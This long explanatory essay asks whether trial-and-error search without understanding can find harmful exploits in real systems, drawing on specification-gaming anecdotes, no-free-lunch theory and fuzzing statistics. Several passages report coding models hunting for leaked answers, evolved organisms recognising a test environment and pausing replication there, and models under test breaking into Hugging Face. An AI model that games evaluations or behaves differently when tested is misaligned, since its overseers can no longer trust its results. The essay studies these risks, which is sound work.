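# Can search without understanding find dangerous exploits in the real world?

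## What is the argument, and what is the reply?

Specification gaming is behaviour in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. Researchers usually call it reward hacking when the system learns from rewards. Stories about it have circulated since the 1990s, mostly by word of mouth and often as jokes, because researchers saw each case as a failed experiment. The stories also raise a safety question, because a fairly crude process found flaws in these tasks that nobody had noticed. Perhaps the same sort of process could find harmful flaws in banking software or a power grid, without anything that could be called understanding.

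Most of the classic cases come from evolutionary algorithms. These algorithms make many candidate designs, score each with a formula called a fitness function, copy the best scorers with small random changes, and repeat. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes about them, many of which involve specification gaming. In 1994, for example, Karl Sims tried to evolve virtual creatures that could move over land. Each creature was a body of connected blocks controlled by a small neural network, and Sims scored it by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or a snake-like wriggle, but got tall, rigid towers that fell over, some of which somersaulted to cover more ground.

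GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving patches, produced a stranger case. Its researchers scored each patched program by how closely its output matched correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and all its peers. In a 1997 class at the University of Texas, students' programs played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One evolved player won many games by immediately requesting a very distant square. The opposing programs expanded their representation of the board to include it, ran out of memory, crashed, and forfeited. This is the closest of the three cases to an attack, because the evolved player crashed somebody else's software.

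*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article for DeepMind, described similar results from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over instead. In a boat-racing game, the designers gave extra reward for hitting green blocks along the course, and the boat went in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

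Current models still use exploits, some far more often than others. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every coding model tested searched for a leaked answer instead of working one out. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%.

We can't tell from the old anecdotes how often a search of this kind finds a flaw, because Lehman and colleagues picked them as a "greatest hits" from 90 submissions.

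### Doubt about insight, doubt about motive

A sceptic would say that the falling tower shows no creativity or insight. Sims's formula did not fully capture his goal, the algorithm tried a great many bodies, and some of them satisfied the formula without meeting the goal. On this deflationary reading of specification gaming, search hit a flaw that nobody had modelled.

This reading goes back at least to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". An essay in The American Scholar still treats her remark as settling the subject. The most direct answer to Lehman and colleagues came in 2018 from the engineer Robert J. Marks, in *Computers can develop creative solutions on their own!*. When Marks evolved a swarm of simulated prey to survive as long as possible, one animal at a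 time led the predators in circles while the rest huddled in a corner. He had not expected self-sacrifice, but it was among the behaviours his program could produce, so he concluded, "It's all program, no creativity." He made the same argument about the somersaulting creatures in Mind Matters' *AI Can Even Exploit Loopholes in the Code!* (2018): the programmers' range of solutions already allowed somersaults, whether they recognised it or not.

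Part of this disagreement is about what "creative" means. Lehman and colleagues call something creative if it is original and effective, while Marks requires a program to do something its programmer cannot account for. Evolution meets the first standard but not the second. They hardly differ on the mechanism, since Lehman and colleagues also write that evolution lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity.

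Marks's point about the allowed range is true but less comforting than it sounds, because any working exploit lies within what its system allows. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier defines a hack in nearly those words in the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. If Marks's point makes the somersault less creative, it does the same for a bank robbery through a badly written payment program.

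Gui applies this reading to current coding models, calling their answer-hunting a "learned shortcut" and "not a sign of intelligence", and blames training environments that leaked their answers. On that account, the search took place during training and the finished model retains the shortcut. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that astonished human experts, and they know of no objective way to draw a line between the two. Anyone who calls the block flip mere search but thinks Move 37 was something more therefore has to explain the difference.

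People who raise this doubt often raise another about motive. They say it is unfair to talk of cheating when the instructions were ambiguous and the system followed them literally. Marks gives a similar example, in which a company trained a neural network to forecast the S&P 500. The forecast curve followed the real one remarkably well, but then someone noticed that it lagged by one step. The network had learned that the best guess for the next hour's price was this hour's price. Marks concludes that "we were really gaming ourselves," since he and his colleagues had asked for minimum error and the network had achieved it.

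It is possible to doubt that a system had a motive without doubting that it had insight. The 2026 post *Stable systems have stable outputs*, which discusses the break-in at the AI-hosting company Hugging Face by models under test, denies that the models wanted to cheat but calls their inference about where to find the answer "deeply impressive". Sims's towers give reason to doubt both motive and insight.

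A system's motive matters little to whether it is dangerous. The US standards agency NIST, writing about models that cheat on evaluations, sets aside whether a model understood that a solution was illegitimate and counts any violation of the evaluator's intent. Harm can be judged the same way. An ambiguous instruction does affect what we can learn about the system that followed it, and gaming does seem to require a flaw in the task. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) found that rates of gaming approached zero on nine control problems whose checker was correct. But real systems have many flaws, and an exploit harms its victim whether or not anyone meant it. Only the doubt about insight could matter, because a process without insight might be too weak to find anything dangerous.

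### The argument

Suppose the sceptic is simply right about insight. The argument then runs:

1. In the classic cases, search found flaws without insight.
2. Real software, institutions and physical systems also have flaws that their designers did not foresee.
3. Search needs only trials and a test of success.
4. So search could find harmful flaws in real systems without insight, and harm needs no insight.

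Search without understanding tries candidates and keeps those that score well, without representing why they work. A trial is one candidate, tried and scored. The test of success is the signal that a trial worked, such as a crash, a profit or a court ruling. In blind search, earlier results don't affect what is tried next, as when someone spins the dials of a lock at random. Feedback-guided search varies the candidates that have scored best so far, as evolution does, and is far more powerful wherever a near miss scores better than a wild one. An exploit is a usable way to turn a flaw to one's advantage, so finding the flaw is only the first step.

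No author seems to have combined all four steps. Each step has defenders, but several of those defenders would reject one of the other steps.

The first premise comes from Marks, and Lehman and colleagues agree about the mechanism. The second comes from Krakovna and colleagues, in reply to the objection that simulator bugs are irrelevant to the real world. They argue that every such bug reflects a false assumption by the designer, and that designers also make false assumptions about the world. Their example is a system for optimising road traffic whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. However, they add that a "sufficiently clever agent" could discover the holes, while under the first premise cleverness is unnecessary.

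Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* contains the purest case of the third premise. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that is "not sentient" and uses a tiny time machine to reset time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the pump is set to heads and the user flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. This is blind search in which a failed trial uses up nothing and leaves no trace, and it requires no understanding of how coins work. The pump breaks down if the specified outcome is too improbable. Likelier ways of producing the outcome turn up more often, with no added bias towards disaster, so the danger depends on how common the harmful ways are among all those that meet the specification.

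Several writers come close to the conclusion by other routes. In *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, J. Mark Bishop argues that computers lack consciousness, genuine understanding and mathematical insight, but may still threaten humanity's existence. The danger he describes comes from escalation between automated systems, which he calls "artificial stupidity", and doesn't involve a search for exploits. Two pricing programs on Amazon once raised their prices in response to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93, and Bishop worries that armed robots on two sides of a border could escalate in a similar way.

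According to the reading-group discussion *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, so a tool can cause the same trouble as an agent. One objection in that discussion is that no agent will emerge while an ordinary constraint solver runs. That is surely true, but the argument holds without an agent, as long as the solver returns a harmful answer and somebody uses it.

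A thought experiment well known among AI safety researchers makes a similar argument about language models. A user asks a model that merely predicts text how to get a lot of paperclips, and it suggests buying some. When the user asks for more creative ideas, it writes a short program that calls the model repeatedly, asks for plans and carries them out. If the user runs the program, its copies multiply and the better-coordinated ones shut down the rest, producing a relentless optimiser that nobody, including the model, set out to build. The intended lesson is that danger comes from optimisation, meaning being very good at reaching outcomes, and that agents are just one of the tools that optimisation finds. The model in the story needs no motive, but it still has to know what programs are and anticipate roughly what this one will do. The story therefore gives little support to the claim that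 harm requires no understanding, though it does support the related claim that harm requires no agency.

### Schneier's extension to society

Schneier has done the most to apply the idea of specification gaming outside the laboratory. His essay treats any system of rules as hackable, and defines a vulnerability as a mistake in the rules that someone can deliberately use. By that standard, tax codes and financial markets have vulnerabilities just as operating systems do, and Schneier expects AI systems to find them faster and in greater numbers than people can fix them. He expects that people will ask AI systems to exploit some of these vulnerabilities, and that systems pursuing innocent goals will also exploit others by accident. He thinks the accidents are more dangerous because nobody may notice them.

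Schneier assumes no malice. In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, a shorter version written for *Wired*, Schneier (2021) writes that an AI will think outside the box because it "won't have a conception of the box". His example is Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect an emissions test and run cleanly only during it. He suggests that an AI told to maximise performance and pass the test might find the same trick without any notion that it was cheating.

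Digital organisms, which have no mind, have evolved to evade a test. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Charles Ofria tried to stop such organisms from evolving to replicate faster. He tested each mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates levelled off, then began to climb again, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and stop replicating there. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, the organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them still passed the test. This is perhaps the best evidence for the first premise, since evading a test is the kind of behaviour people would most readily attribute to cunning. But the experiment took place in a simulated world, where generations of organisms could breed and die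 using few resources.

Schneier's own real-world example is the recommendation engine. He writes that nobody programmed these systems to push people towards extreme content; they tried things, measured the results, and did more of whatever raised engagement. If his account is right, feedback-guided search found a weakness in human attention without any theory of how attention works. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because the platforms could test recommendations on vast numbers of users, clicks showed within moments whether each one had worked, and a failed recommendation did the platform almost no harm.

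He acknowledges that such conditions are sometimes missing. He says someone must formalise the rules, set a goal and provide feedback before an AI can start on a problem. He doubts that an AI would have invented the curved hockey stick, which takes some understanding of players' bodies and the aerodynamics of a puck. He also writes that hackers of any kind are "only as good as their understanding" of their target, which seems to conflict with the third premise. Ambiguity in human rules therefore gives some protection in the near term. Elsewhere in the Belfer Center essay, however, he says that systems built on loose social norms have more loopholes than rigid ones. The two remarks are compatible. A vague rule may have more flaws yet be harder to search, because there is no quick way to test whether a trick has worked.

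In 2021 the Belfer Center's *Exploring a World of AI Hackers* summarised all this as "still science fiction", though "not stupid science fiction". Schneier restated the thesis in May 2026 in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had proved very good at finding software vulnerabilities. He now expects AI to propose large numbers of tax loopholes, many of them useless, and attorneys and accountants to identify the ones that work. This division of labour is plausible, but it involves much more than search without understanding, because he credits the models with reasoning and relies on trained people to judge the results.

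### The reply

Even if search needs only trials and a test, the argument works only if search can run enough trials on the real system, or on a faithful copy, and if something can score them reliably. The four steps leave this premise unstated, and the reply denies it on two grounds.

Search is harder in the real world partly because a trial can take months, cost money and be seen by other people. A bank that notices a run of peculiar transactions may freeze the account well before the search has made any progress. Some trials are also irreversible, because a searcher who wrecks the machine or goes to prison can't vary the candidate and try again. In simulation, by contrast, Sims's creatures lived for ten simulated seconds, and a bad one had no consequences. Lehman and colleagues point out that simulated physics often runs much faster than real time, which permits experiments that would be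 infeasible in the physical world.

The other is the number of candidates. Marks denies that evolution is creative, and says it works because programmers build in a bias that steers the search towards the goal. They need to because there may be "trillions of trillions" of possible solutions, too many for any computer to go through one by one. If he is right, the understanding comes from the programmer. A search for exploits in an unfamiliar system would have to get its steering from somewhere else, and the obvious source is a world model, an internal representation that predicts what actions will do before the searcher takes them. This lets the searcher discard most candidates without trying them.

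An experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, also in Lehman and colleagues' collection, shows why the classic cases may make search look more capable than it is. They evolved small wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution needs a delicate balance between the two wheels, but many of the evolved robots spun their way to the light instead. The analysis showed that spinning solutions fill an extremely large part of the space of possible designs and the textbook one fills a tiny part, so search had found the more plentiful kind. Lehman and colleagues similarly say that loopholes are often simpler for evolution to reach than the outcome the researcher wanted. The anecdotes do not settle whether the dangerous flaws in a well-defended system are also plentiful.

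Defenders of the argument reply that search needs to find only one flaw, so it does not have to cover the whole space. The number of trials it needs then depends on how common flaws are and how much guidance a near miss gives. The trials can also be run in a simulator, an external copy or imitation of the system on which failures are harmless, but the results then depend heavily on the quality of the copy. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, and almost at once got near-perfect scores. The evolved controllers were producing forces so large that the number overflowed and the simulator sometimes recorded zero. The search had found a flaw in the simulator, and its solution was useless for landing an aeroplane. A program copied exactly onto another computer does not have this problem, which is one reason to expect the argument to hold up better for software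 than for aircraft.

### Three senses of "suffice"

Whether search without understanding is enough to find dangerous exploits depends on what "enough" means, and people on both sides shift between three meanings.

Search may be enough in principle, because some run of trials would hit the flaw and the test would detect it. This claim is very weak, since it is true of any system with a flaw, a finite list of candidates and a working test, and the Outcome Pump doesn't establish anything stronger.

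Search without understanding may suffice in practice, meaning that someone who might actually run the search has enough money and time for the expected number of trials and would accept the risk of being discovered. Nearly all of the reply concerns this sense of "suffice".

Or search without understanding may be enough to cause serious harm. To do that, it has to produce a working exploit, not just find a flaw, and the exploit has to give access to something important. The tic-tac-toe player easily met the first two standards, but it only made some students lose a game.

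A door with a four-digit keypad illustrates the different senses of the question. There are 10,000 codes, so guessing will open it in principle. If the keypad locks for a day after every five wrong entries, trying them all takes more than five years, and few burglars would spend that long. Even if a burglar gets in, there may be nothing worth stealing.

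## When is trial and error cheap enough to work?

The time and money a search takes depend on how likely each trial is to succeed, how much time and money each trial takes, and how many trials can run at once. If each trial is an independent random guess that succeeds with probability p, the expected number of trials is 1/p. To see why, call that number E. The first trial always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and leaves the searcher back at the start. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. For example, getting a six from a fair die takes six rolls on average, because p = 1/6.

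The total computation a search uses is the number of trials times the computation each one takes. The time it takes is the number of trials times the length of each, divided by the number running in parallel. A thousand machines therefore finish a long random search about a thousand times faster than one machine, but use the same amount of computation.

If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes 1/p trials on average, but the actual number varies widely. The probability that k trials all fail is (1 − p)^k, or roughly e^(−pk) when p is small. A searcher limited to 1/p trials therefore succeeds only about 63% of the time, and needs about three times as many trials to succeed 95% of the time.

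### Guessing four bytes

Suppose a program misbehaves only when someone enters one particular four-byte value. A byte has 256 possible values, so there are 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, possible entries. Random guessing takes about that many trials on average, or about half as many if the searcher never repeats a guess.

Now suppose the program responds slightly more slowly when the first byte is right, more slowly still when the second is right too, and so on. The searcher guesses until the first byte is right, which takes 256 trials on average, then keeps that byte and moves on to the next. All four bytes take about 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials. The searcher still doesn't know what the value is for or why the response times differ.

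| When the searcher gets a signal | Average number of trials | Time at 1,000 trials a second | Time at one trial a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when all four bytes are right | 4,294,967,296 | 50 days | 12 million years |
| When the first two bytes are right, then when all four are | 131,072 | 2 minutes | 359 years |
| After each correct byte in turn | 1,024 | 1 second | 2.8 years |
| After each correct bit in turn | 64 | Under a tenth of a second | 64 days |

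The byte-by-byte signal cuts the number of trials by a factor of about four million. A blind searcher would need about four million machines to get the same speed-up from hardware. With an eight-byte value, no practical amount of hardware would make up the difference. At 1,000 trials a second, the blind search would take about 585 million years and the guided one about two seconds.

The cost of a trial matters just as much. If a trial costs a millionth of a dollar, the blind four-byte search costs about $4,300, which a determined hobbyist could pay. At a dollar a trial, the blind search costs about $4.3 billion and the guided search about $1,000. Faster computers help only if the trials run on computers, and they make almost no difference if a trial means filing a tax return and waiting to see whether the authorities object.

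Guided search also gains less from parallel machines. Blind guesses don't depend on each other, so any number of machines can split them. A guided searcher must find the first byte before starting on the second. With 256 machines, it can test every value of a byte at once and finish in four rounds, but finishing in two rounds would take 65,536 machines.

The same arithmetic can include the risk of discovery. Suppose each trial has a probability q of getting the searcher caught and stopped. The chance of succeeding first is about p/(p + q). If q is one in a million, the blind searcher has about one chance in 4,300 of finding the four-byte value, while the byte-by-byte searcher succeeds 99.9% of the time. If q is one in a hundred, even the byte-by-byte searcher succeeds less than 1% of the time, so an alert defender can defeat a search that would otherwise take one second of computing.

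Trial and error is relatively easy in fuzzing, in which testers feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. The testers run their own copy of the program, so a crash doesn't disrupt anyone else.

### Many tries or one

The more time or resources each trial takes, the cleverer the searcher needs to be. In *Selection vs Control*, an AI Alignment Forum essay, Demski divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process repeatedly makes and scores candidates, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can correct its course as it flies, but it can't fly a hundred times and keep the best flight.

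The effort needed to check a candidate links the two. When checking takes almost no effort, the searcher can check every candidate and take the best. As checking takes more effort, the searcher can make fewer checks and has to choose them better. If checking took infinite effort, the searcher would get only one try and would have to choose it well using what it already knew about the problem. Demski gives the source code of the objective function as an example of such knowledge. In the four-byte case, a single guess has one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, unless the guesser can read the value in the program's code.

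One of Demski's borderline cases, the multi-armed bandit problem, resembles probing a live system. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Demski classes this as control because the gambler wins or loses real money on every pull, although it resembles selection in that the odds never change and every machine is always available. Similarly, an attacker who tries odd transactions on a real bank pays fees and raises suspicion with each failure. If the attacker had a private copy of the bank's software, trying the same transactions on it would be ordinary selection.

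The search can also change when each trial takes a lot of time or resources. Demski points out that a good search algorithm already has to choose its next trial carefully, and that some algorithms model how scores vary across the candidates. If trials are demanding enough, it may be worth using such a model to plan the most informative ones. That is no longer quite searching without understanding, although the model describes the pattern of scores and may not represent the system that produces them.

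Demski calls the two kinds of optimisation clusters rather than precise categories, and treats the resources each trial takes as only part of the difference between them. Natural selection is an awkward case because it plainly selects, but its trials are living organisms, and the failures die. It shows that trial and error can work in the physical world, at least with an enormous number of parallel trials and a very long time to run them.

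### Searching the world or a map of it

A related distinction is whether the search uses real objects or data about them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the heaviest one that weighs no more than a reference weight. With a balance scale, they can compare each rock with the reference, discard it if it is heavier, and otherwise compare it with the best rock so far. This is search in the territory, because every step handles a real rock. They could instead weigh all the rocks first, enter the masses in a spreadsheet, and run the same comparisons on the numbers, which is search in the map. After the spreadsheet search, they still have to find the right rock in the pile.

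Making a map takes work up front but saves work overall if the map is used enough. With 1,000 rocks and 100 different reference weights, the balance could require up to about 200,000 comparisons. The spreadsheet requires 1,100 weighings, after which each search takes almost no work. Similarly, surveying a city is expensive, but millions of people can then use the street map to plan routes without driving them.

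But a map can also introduce errors. The scale may drift, someone may mistype a number, or the searcher may pick up the wrong rock. The balance method needs only a working balance. A map also leaves things out. The spreadsheet can't help someone find the most beautiful rock, because nobody recorded beauty.

The last problem is serious for a search that aims to find flaws. An exploit often depends on something the designers overlooked, and if they also drew the map, they probably left it out there too. As Demski says, a search inside a model can only do as well as the model allows. Searching the territory can find a flaw that nobody modelled, but each trial then takes the resources of a real one. An exact copy of a program avoids this trade-off, because it takes as few resources to run as a map and contains the same flaws as the original. It is harder to say how far simulators can do this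 for other systems, and whether a successful searcher must end up with a world model anyway.

### Why "no free lunch" does not settle it

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved a theorem that seems to rule out any general advantage from guided search. It concerns a finite set of candidates, a finite set of possible scores, and every possible objective function, meaning every way of assigning a score to each candidate. The algorithms it covers never try the same candidate twice, and they are "black-box", which means that they learn about the function only from the scores of candidates they have tried. Averaged over all the functions with equal weight, any two such algorithms perform equally well on any measure of performance. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) states the result for deterministic algorithms. In symbols, let F be the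 set of all functions, d(f, a) the sequence of scores that algorithm a sees in its first m trials on function f, and P the performance measure. Then for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any m:

Σ P(d(f, a₁)) = Σ P(d(f, a₂)), with both sums over every f in F.

For example, suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. If the search tries A first and A scores 1, four functions remain. B scores 1 in two of them and 0 in the other two, so the result for A gives no information about B, and it doesn't matter which candidate comes next.

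The theorem depends on giving equal weight to every function, including vast numbers that look like random noise. Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. For a set of equally likely functions, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's scores among the candidates always gives another function in the set.

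Whether the theorem applies to the four-byte example depends on how the program reacts to guesses. If it reacts only to the complete value, one candidate scores 1 and all the others score 0. Shuffling those scores gives a program with a different secret value, which was equally possible. The theorem therefore applies, and no black-box search that avoids repeats can beat any other. If the program reacts to each correct byte, shuffling the response times almost always gives a pattern that no such program could produce. The theorem then doesn't apply, so the guided search can win by a factor of millions.

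Most practical problems seem to be of this second kind. Igel and Toussaint report that sets closed under permutation are a negligible share of all possible sets, and that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely to be among them. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) finds that when candidates are real numbers, no-free-lunch theorems fail except in a few extreme cases. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist quoted in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, calls the theorem a "myth" with little practical implication, because nobody wants the maximum of a white-noise function.

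Cases where a search gets no useful feedback may deserve more weight in computer security, because defenders sometimes create them on purpose. A well-designed password check gives the same response to every wrong password, in the same amount of time, so an attacker can't tell a near miss from a wild guess and use that to guide the next attempt.

Structure alone doesn't help a searcher using the wrong method. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert argued that showing that some problems are more likely than others in practice does not, by itself, tell anyone which algorithm to use. For every assumption about likely problems that favours one algorithm, other assumptions favour its rivals. Anyone who designs a search algorithm makes such an assumption, usually without stating it, by choosing what sort of problem to work on.

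This supports Marks's claim that the programmer steers the search. In the four-byte example, someone decided to treat each byte separately and to measure response times. A programmer who always replaced the whole value and recorded only crashes would have faced 4.3 billion trials on the same program. But that programmer could choose the better method without knowing the secret value, or even that the program had a flaw, and could reuse it on many other programs. The knowledge a search needs can therefore be fairly general, and much less than an understanding of the target.

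### The case that the real world is too slow

The reply to the argument is strongest when trials are slow, defenders are watchful and nothing signals that an attempt came close. If there is only one target, the searcher can't run trials in parallel, and if the defenders change it after a failed attempt, earlier results become less useful. At one trial a day, a million copies of the target would cut the blind four-byte search from 12 million years to 12, but nobody has that many copies of a power grid. A map good enough to replace real trials would have to contain most of the understanding that the search was meant to do without.

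Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They argue that AI's transformative effects will take decades because there are "speed limits" on developing methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to use them. Much of their argument is about the time and risk that trials involve. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars drove in more realistic conditions and gathered better data, but this took more than two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the difference to safety, which limited how much each round of the loop could expand on the last.

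*Lab vs. Life* uses an incident with Waymo's driverless taxis to illustrate why developers need field trials. The taxis crowded into a parking lot reserved for idle cars and began honking at one another in the middle of the night. It is hard to imagine anyone simulating that beforehand.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect stricter limits when AI has to discover things people don't yet know. Learning about drugs or economic policy probably requires experiments on people and organisations, and they argue that societies won't, and shouldn't, let AI developers scale up such experiments rapidly. In a later post, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that many of the limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. The time a court takes to reach a verdict is one example.

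In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put more weight than before on whether success is easy to verify. They say that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where it is, and see "a growing chasm" between those tasks and open-ended ones. Among exploits, crashing a program would count as easy to verify, while a clever reading of a tax treaty would count as open-ended.

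### What the critics answered

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 forecast, disputes the comparison with self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers usually learn to drive within months, and a few manage tolerably after 20 hours of practice or less, so any limit the real world places on learning speed must allow learning at least that fast. It attributes the cars' slow progress to poor data efficiency, meaning that they needed far more experience than a person to learn the same thing, and sees no reason why future AI should not match or beat people at this.

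This argument works well for capable AI systems, but it doesn't apply to search without understanding. A teenager can learn to drive in so few hours because they already know a lot about roads, objects and other people, and can foresee the harm of driving into a wall. This data efficiency comes largely from having a world model. So both sides of this dispute could accept that a process which has to learn everything from its own failures will be slow wherever failures are slow and costly.

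In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra objected that regulation and human preferences won't constrain harmful uses of AI the way they constrain helpful ones. Self-driving cars have advanced slowly partly because people are reluctant to be test subjects, but an attacker doesn't need anyone's consent. Cotra also distinguished between when AI will have transformed every job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, and where the first explosive consequences will appear. A search for exploits concerns the second question, because the searcher can pick whichever valuable target is easiest to test.

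Cotra also asked about training AI on games, code and simulations, where data is easy to collect, and then using it in messier settings. Narayanan agreed that if such training generalised well, or if someone built truly convincing simulations, that would be strong evidence against the speed limit. He also distinguished how hard data is to collect from how much damage errors do, and thinks the damage explains much of why AI agents work well on some tasks and not others. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

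Narayanan disputed the common argument that attackers have the advantage in computer security because they can automatically probe a million points and need only one to fail. He said that defenders can automate their scanning too, and that a good system has several layers of defence, so one weak point isn't enough. How much the layers help depends on what the attacker can see. Suppose a system has four layers, and a random attempt gets through each with probability 1/256. If the attacker learns nothing until an attempt gets through all four at once, an attack takes 4.3 billion attempts on average. If the attacker can tell when each layer has been breached and continue from there, the average is 1,024. To bring it back to 4.3 billion, the defenders must notice the first breach and close it before the attacker reaches the next layer.

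## What has random testing found in software, and what does it miss?

The best data on search without understanding come from fuzzing, the practice of feeding random input to programs. Testers have done this since the 1980s, and they can count both the inputs they try and the crashes they cause.

In *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1989), Miller, Fredriksen and So trace the idea of random testing to a stormy night when one of them was working from home over a telephone line. The rain put stray characters on the line, which was normal, but he was surprised that they crashed programs, including basic parts of the operating system. In autumn 1988 Miller put the idea on a list of projects for his graduate class at the University of Wisconsin.

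The three researchers wrote a program called fuzz, which produced up to 100,000 random characters at a time. They fed its output to 88 utilities, such as text editors, compilers and a mail program, on seven versions of Unix. They counted a failure only when a utility crashed or hung, not when it gave a wrong answer. On the six versions they tested widely, between 24% and 33% of the utilities failed. Even on IBM's AIX, which had gone through commercial product testing, 12 of the 49 utilities they tried failed.

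The generator of random characters had no information about its targets, but it found flaws because they were so common. Many of the failures came from code that copied input into a fixed space in memory without checking that it would fit. The Internet worm, a recent attack in which a program spread itself from computer to computer, got in partly through the same mistake.

### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

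Most fuzzers now use feedback. A coverage-guided fuzzer works as follows:

1. The tester compiles the program with extra instructions that record which parts of the code run, and usually supplies some sample inputs, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its collection and changes it at random, for example by replacing a byte.
3. It runs the program on the changed input.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input and reports it.
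5. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection. Otherwise it throws the input away.
6. It goes back to step 2, often hundreds or thousands of times a second.

This is the same loop that produced Sims's falling towers, with coverage as the fitness function. The tester wants to find crashes but can't tell when an input has come close to causing one, so reaching new code serves as a usable substitute.

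In a talk for Never Work in Theory, the computer scientist Marcel Böhme described a program that checks its input one character at a time and crashes only on "bad!". This resembles the four-byte example with a signal after each byte, but a coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 10,000 inputs instead of 1,024 because it randomly picks which character to change and which saved input to start from. Its chance of picking the first character and changing it to "b" is 1/4 × 1/256, or one in 1,024. Each success adds another saved input to pick from, so the second step takes about 2,048 tries and all four steps together take about 10,240.

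Böhme also compared blind guessing with a tool that analyses the code to work out which inputs lead down each path. The tool would need about three inputs, while blind guessing needs about four billion. Guessing can still be faster, because Böhme's computer could generate that many inputs in 6.3 seconds and the analysis may take longer.

### A trillion inputs per bug

Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software, in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) reported in *OSS-Fuzz* that the service was processing 10 trillion test inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects. They considered 264 of the bugs potential security vulnerabilities. Allowing for a slow start, that is roughly a trillion inputs per bug. At one trial a second, a trillion trials would take about 32,000 years.

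By May 2025, Google's OSS-Fuzz service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects, according to the latest totals on its *OSS-Fuzz* page. *Does Programming Language Matter?* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service was fuzzing 1,311 projects by September 2025. The flaws it found were in software that people rely on, including OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic. They are strong evidence that search can find flaws in practice, at least when the searcher has a copy of the program and a great many computers.

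The developers of each project still have to write fuzz targets, small programs that pass the fuzzer's input to the code under test. To do this, they need to know how to call the code, but not where its bugs are.

### Why each new flaw takes more machines

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what happens when a tester adds more machines. They ran two popular coverage-guided fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using over four years of processor time. LibFuzzer ran for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and on 25 that Google uses to compare fuzzers, each with at least one known vulnerability. AFL ran on six others, for four days at a time on all but libxml2, a library for reading structured documents, which it fuzzed for 90 days. They repeated each experiment four to 20 times.

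"Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery" found that finding the same flaws twice as fast takes twice as many machines. For example, LibFuzzer ran for five hours and 55 minutes on one machine before 166 of its runs on the OSS-Fuzz programs had crashed, and 512 machines would reach that number in under a minute. Finding more flaws in the same time is much harder, because each new flaw requires multiplying the number of machines by some factor, perhaps two. On the 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, a straight line relating the number of extra vulnerabilities to the number of times the machines were doubled explained over 97% of the variation.

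Some programs did worse than that. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. Coverage of libxml2, however, unexpectedly jumped and then settled into a second straight line.

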